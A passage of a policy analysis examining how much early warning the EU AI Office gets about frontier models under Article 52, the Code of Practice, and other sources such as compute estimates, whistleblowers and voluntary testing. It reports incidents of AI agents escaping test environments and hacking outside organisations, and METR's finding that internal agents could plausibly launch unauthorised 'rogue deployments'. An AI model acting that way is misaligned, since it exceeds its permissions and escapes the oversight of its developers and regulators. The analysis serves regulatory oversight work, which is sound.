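| About 19 | Last day for it to give the office access to the framework |
| 200 | Release; the model report or an interim version is due |
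| About 221 | Last day for a delayed model report |

For about six months, from day 19 to day 200, the Code requires no further document about this model. If an established company confirmed its framework years earlier, its notice may be the only new document before launch.

Some clues may come from documents about the company's other models. In its framework, the company must estimate when it expects to have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has now, and it may give the estimate as a range or a probability distribution. Each model report must outline plans for developing the model over the next six months and how more advanced models may differ. A company must usually update the report on its most capable models every six months, but it may skip an update if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, so a missing update can hint at a release. Samwald and colleagues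 treat all information about future plans as subject to change, so a wrong forecast is not a breach.

Signatories also report serious incidents at any point in a model's life. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, and officials might first learn of an unreleased model from such a report.

The Code binds only companies that signed it. According to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. The European Commission expects other providers to show how they comply by different means, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and access.

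None of these deadlines creates a standstill, so a company does not have to wait for a reply before it launches. If it confirms its framework two weeks before launch, the AI Office may have only one week to read it.

### Which powers work before release

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office has been able to compel providers to comply since August 2026. But some of its powers make sense only for a model that is already on the market.

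| Power | Use on an unreleased model | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Informal dialogue | Yes | The developer may decline |
| Request for information | On the Commission's reading | The developer may deny being a provider |
| Evaluation of the model | On the Commission's reading | The same, and there must be a model to test |
| Required safeguards | On the Commission's reading | The same |
| Restriction of supply | Possibly, to limit a planned launch | The developer may deny that any duty yet applies |
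| Withdrawal or recall | No | There is nothing to withdraw |
| Urgent interim measures | On the Commission's reading | The Commission must find an apparent infringement |

Article 92 gives the Commission the power to evaluate "general-purpose AI models". The definition of that term excludes models still in research or development, as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* notes beside the article's text. The developer's objections to early notice therefore also apply to most of the powers. They are weaker for a company that already sells a model in the Union. The company is plainly that model's provider, so the Commission can ask whether it is meeting its duties for the model, which for a signatory include describing its six-month plans. A newcomer with nothing on the market could refuse to answer and contest any fine.

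The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how evaluations work. It has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. When the Commission demands access, it must specify the means and the time limit. It may ask for the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model, or any level of access the company's own employees have. It may also require the company to switch off logging, so that the company cannot see which tests the evaluators run.

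The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with providers over at least the previous 12 months. This rule is sensible, but it may make the best-qualified candidates the hardest to appoint, because the most experienced evaluators often work with providers.

Article 5 of the regulation is the closest thing in EU law to a power to stop a launch. Before opening formal proceedings, the Commission may order urgent interim measures, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". It can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage, for example to health, and a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act. Under the Commission's reading of Article 52, failing to notify could be that infringement. Under the release reading, a developer can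 hardly infringe the Act before launch, so the order would come too late to prevent the launch.

A developer could also challenge the Commission's power to keep a model off the market. The Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions that let it set arrangements for evaluations and safeguards for proceedings. An implementing act may fill in the details of a law but may not add to it, and this power looks like more than a procedural detail. The Commission could reply that Article 93 of the Act already lets it request a restriction and the regulation only lets it act faster, but neither side's argument is clearly better.

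Fines come too late to affect a launch. The Commission must give a provider at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings, and has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. A developer that fails to give notice may therefore be fined long after the model has been replaced.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). The questions covered safety, security and copyright. Mills dates the requests to 1 September 2026, while Mätzler dates them to 24 August.

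On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU, so outsiders cannot easily learn even what is already on the market.

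A month later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. The AI Office requested information from both companies after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient.

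*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these cases. The dispute also matters for early notice, because if Article 2(8) exempts a developer's tests even when an agent escapes from them, the AI Office would struggle to demand information about a model that has never left the laboratory. But the companies can answer the questions without conceding that the Act applies, so these cases may never produce a ruling. The Commission does not appear to have fined any provider or restricted any model by early December 2026.

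### What a notice predicts

A notice gives no launch date, so officials would have to estimate one. If a developer estimates compute by multiplying the number of chips by the length of the run, its notice may show how long pre-training will take. The notice won't show this if the developer instead bases its estimate on the size of the model and its data. Even if officials know the length of the run, they have to guess how long post-training, testing and internal use will last.

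The internal leads that Pistillo reports range widely, from METR's average of about two months in early 2026 to six months for GPT-4. In the worked example, pre-training ends on day 65. If staff began using the model that day, a two-month lead would put the release at about day 125, and a six-month lead at about day 245. An industry average is also a poor guide to any single company's next release.

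A two-month lead may matter more than it used to. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's later estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the historical rate, a developer makes about four months' worth of progress in two months.

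Officials learn even less about what a model will be able to do from a notice. The Commission asks for forecasts of test results only when a developer contests its model's classification. The AI Office therefore gets capability forecasts mainly from companies that believe their models are weak.

An official who knew only how much compute each model had used could not have predicted which would succeed in a recent test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that both OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The models had their safeguards off and some extra access from a setup error, and nobody was defending the network. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

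### One notice for many releases

A single notice can cover a long series of releases, because the Commission counts everything a provider builds from one large pre-training run as the same model.

Whether OpenAI owed the Commission a separate notice for GPT-6.2 Astra depends on how it made the model. If OpenAI refined GPT-6 Astra, the Commission would regard the two versions as one model and OpenAI would owe no second notice. If GPT-6.2 Astra came from a new pre-training run above the threshold, it was a new model and OpenAI owed a notice around the start of that run. It is unknown which of these happened, how much compute either version took, or whether OpenAI notified the Commission of either. The version numbers don't show how GPT-6.2 Astra was made, because a company can number its products as it likes.

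OpenAI might also have continued pre-training from GPT-6 Astra's weights. Even if this used as much compute as the original run, the result would probably still count as the same model because the work followed from that run. Another company that continued pre-training OpenAI's model would have to notify the Commission once it used more than a third of the original compute. The Guidelines set no such limit for the original developer, although its new version could differ from the original just as much.

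The UK institute's evidence suggests that a second notice for GPT-6.2 Astra would have added little about cyber risk, because GPT-6 Astra had already beaten the hardest test. Officials needed to anticipate the step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. It is just as uncertain whether those two models share a pre-training run.

The same question comes up more often with Google's recent releases. Artificial Analysis, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), counted four models in seven weeks, or one about every 16 days. The Commission might have been entitled to four notices or only one, depending on how Google trained the models. Not every release was an advance in capability. In November, Gemini 4 Neon ranked only third on the firm's index, which Gemini 4 Carbon had led in October.

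The Code partly fills this gap. A signatory that changes a model in a way that materially undermines its earlier safety case must reassess the risks and finish updating its model report before releasing the changed version. But it then has five business days to give the AI Office access to the updated report, so officials may see it after the public has the new version. If a signatory used the permitted delay of 15 business days and released models at Google's pace, the report on one release could arrive after the next release.

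### Compute estimates, data centres and chips

The AI Office need not rely on developers alone. The table compares a notice with other sources of warning.

| Source | What it reveals | Main error | Warning before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 52 notice | Planned compute | No date or capability; the run may change | About seven months in the worked example |
| Outside compute estimates | Rough compute of known models | Often a factor of three | Usually none |
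| Data-centre and chip records | What a company could train | They do not identify a model | A year or more |
| Scientific panel | Experts' suspicions about a model | Members may lack inside information | Usually little |
| Whistleblowers | Particular facts from inside | Tips may be partial or wrong | Anything from none to many months |
| Capability forecasts | When an ability may appear | Months or years | Long, but for the whole field |
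| Voluntary testing | Measured abilities | Noisy results; access can end | Days or weeks |

Outside researchers estimate a model's training compute from published details or, if there are none, from clues such as its speed and price. The research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. Such estimates help the Commission find models it has not been notified about, but they usually cover models already announced.

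The accuracy of outside estimates matters most near the threshold. Suppose an estimate could be wrong by a factor of three either way. For the model of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP in the worked example, the estimate would fall between 1.2 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^26, entirely above the threshold. For a model of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, it would fall between 3.7 × 10^24 and 3.3 × 10^25, so regulators could not tell from it whether the developer owed a notice.

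Data centres give the longest warning because companies need land, permits and power connections before they can install chips. But officials can no longer infer much about a particular model from a large site. The 16,000 chips in the worked example reach 10^25 FLOP in 18 days, and 100,000 of them would reach it in three. Any company with such a site could cross the threshold at almost any time, or use the chips to answer customers' questions instead.

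Sales and export records show who has bought AI chips, though manufacturers and the American government hold most of these records. EU law requires operators of data centres above 500 kilowatts to report their energy use each year, but most of the largest training runs take place outside the EU. The AI Office can best use both sources to decide which companies to talk to.

### Experts, insiders and forecasters

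Alerts from the Act's scientific panel can lead the Commission to designate a model. The panel's members can recognise the importance of a new training method or a surprising result sooner than most officials. However, an alert needs reasons and evidence, and outside experts rarely have either for a model they have never used. The panel is likely to be more useful after release, for small, highly capable models that fall below the compute threshold.

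Employees know much more about upcoming releases. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool, as well as a complaint tool and a channel for companies that build on others' models. An engineer could use the whistleblower tool to tell the office that a launch is three weeks away or that managers have ignored a test result. Samwald and colleagues say one sign of a healthy safety culture is that a company doesn't retaliate against people who take such concerns to the authorities.

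Most of these engineers work in the United States, where EU whistleblower protection is hard to enforce. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report to the state's attorney general or a federal authority, but it does not mention foreign regulators. The AI Office cannot plan its work around tips in any case, because it cannot know when the next one will come or whether the sender has all the relevant information.

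Forecasters try to predict when models will reach a given level of ability. A common measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes about half the time, measured in the hours a human expert would need. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes how quickly a careful forecast can fail. In January 2026, the best measured model had a time horizon of about five hours on software tasks. Cotra predicted that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours.

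Less than two months later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Anthropic had released the model only two and a half months after the previous record holder, and on the old trend its time horizon would have been about six and a half hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, concluded that her forecast was much too conservative. But the test included few very long tasks, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the model might have been barely better than its predecessor or more than ten times better.

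In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Forecasts of the more distant future have shifted even more. Lifland and colleagues now all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027. Previously, even the most bullish of them gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. Such forecasts can help the AI Office decide how many evaluators to hire, but not which week to keep them available for a launch.

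### Voluntary testing

Officials can get the most direct evidence by testing an unreleased model, but for now they mostly depend on developers' consent to do so. METR, a private evaluator, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could make these deployments very robust against security measures. The AI Office could not learn anything like this from a compute estimate. But the study covered two months, and METR only tentatively planned to repeat it in late 2026.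 Companies can introduce and replace several models between two studies.

Companies also control what evaluators may publish. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had a legitimate concern that this information might speed up competitors' work. A regulator that reads only the public version has to take METR's judgment largely on trust.

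The UK AI Security Institute can test models before release by agreement with their developers. These agreements are easily disrupted. In September 2026, the US government asked developers to let American agencies test new models before the institute did. A developer could comply and still give the institute access later, so the request is more likely to delay the institute's access than to end it.

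If the launch date does not move, however, delaying access can have much the same effect as withdrawing it. Suppose American officials take the 30 days that the voluntary US framework allows. If a laboratory has a testable model 40 days before launch, the institute has ten days left with it before the public gets access. If the model is ready only 30 days before launch, the institute gets access no earlier than the public.

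The AI Office is in an even weaker position if it relies on British findings, because it then needs both the laboratory's consent and the institute's willingness to share. The Commission's own power to evaluate models is formally much stronger. The office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, according to Mätzler, but it still needs to learn about a model early enough to test it.

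### What a better trigger might combine

Article 52 relies on planned compute alone. A legislator could add capability results, the start of internal use or the intended release date, each of which would give officials information that a compute estimate does not.

| Trigger | What it adds | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planned compute | The earliest warning | Reports on abandoned runs; misses small, capable models |
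| Capability results | Evidence of actual danger | Disputed tests, and a reason to test less |
| Start of internal use | A usable model to examine, often weeks before release | Disputes over when use begins; exposure of internal operations |
| Intended release date | A date to prepare for | Frequent changes, a risk of leaks, and perhaps a delay |

Planned compute is already in the law, and developers can easily calculate it. But it misses some releases, so a legislator could keep it to decide which companies must report and use other events to decide when they must do so.

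Capability results are the most direct measure of the risk, but they make a poor trigger for notice on their own. If the law had required notice once a model's time horizon passed 24 hours, nobody could have said whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the line, since its confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. A company could also postpone the decisive test until just before launch. Requiring results at fixed stages would work better. Signatories already promise to run lighter evaluations during development at trigger points they choose, so sending a summary to the AI Office would add little work. The companies would have to accept that officials will see some alarming results from unfinished models.

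The start of internal use is the most promising addition. On METR's estimate for early 2026, it would give roughly two months' warning on average, and a working model would already exist to examine. Companies often give staff several snapshots of the same model, so the law would need to require one notice when use first becomes substantial, and another only if a later snapshot is materially more capable. Both "substantial" and "materially" would be open to dispute. The number of users and the model's permissions could show whether use is substantial in most cases, but the company would have to reveal a good deal about how it operates.

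The AI Office most obviously lacks a model's intended release date. This is also what competitors would most like to know, and a leak could move the share price of a listed company. Companies often change launch dates, so the law would have to let them correct a date without penalty. Legislators would also have to decide whether to set a minimum notice period. Without one, a company could file the day before launch, which may give the office no useful warning. A 30-day minimum would turn the notice into a standstill, because the company would have to wait before launching.

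If Google kept up its autumn pace of one release every 16 days, a 30-day period would also leave the office with about two Google launches under review at any time, and a 60-day period with nearly four. To keep the workload manageable, the law could exempt versions that are no more capable than one already on sale, as the Code does for some updates. The developer would need test results to claim the exemption.

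Under a combined duty, the company in the worked example might file a short notice of planned compute when pre-training begins on day 0. If substantial internal use started on day 100, it would then file its latest test results and a likely release date, which it would correct whenever its plans changed. The AI Office would get its first notice 16 days later than under the Commission's current reading, but it would have a model to test 100 days before launch. If the company later released a much more capable version from the same pre-training run, it would have to file again, which Article 52 does not now require.
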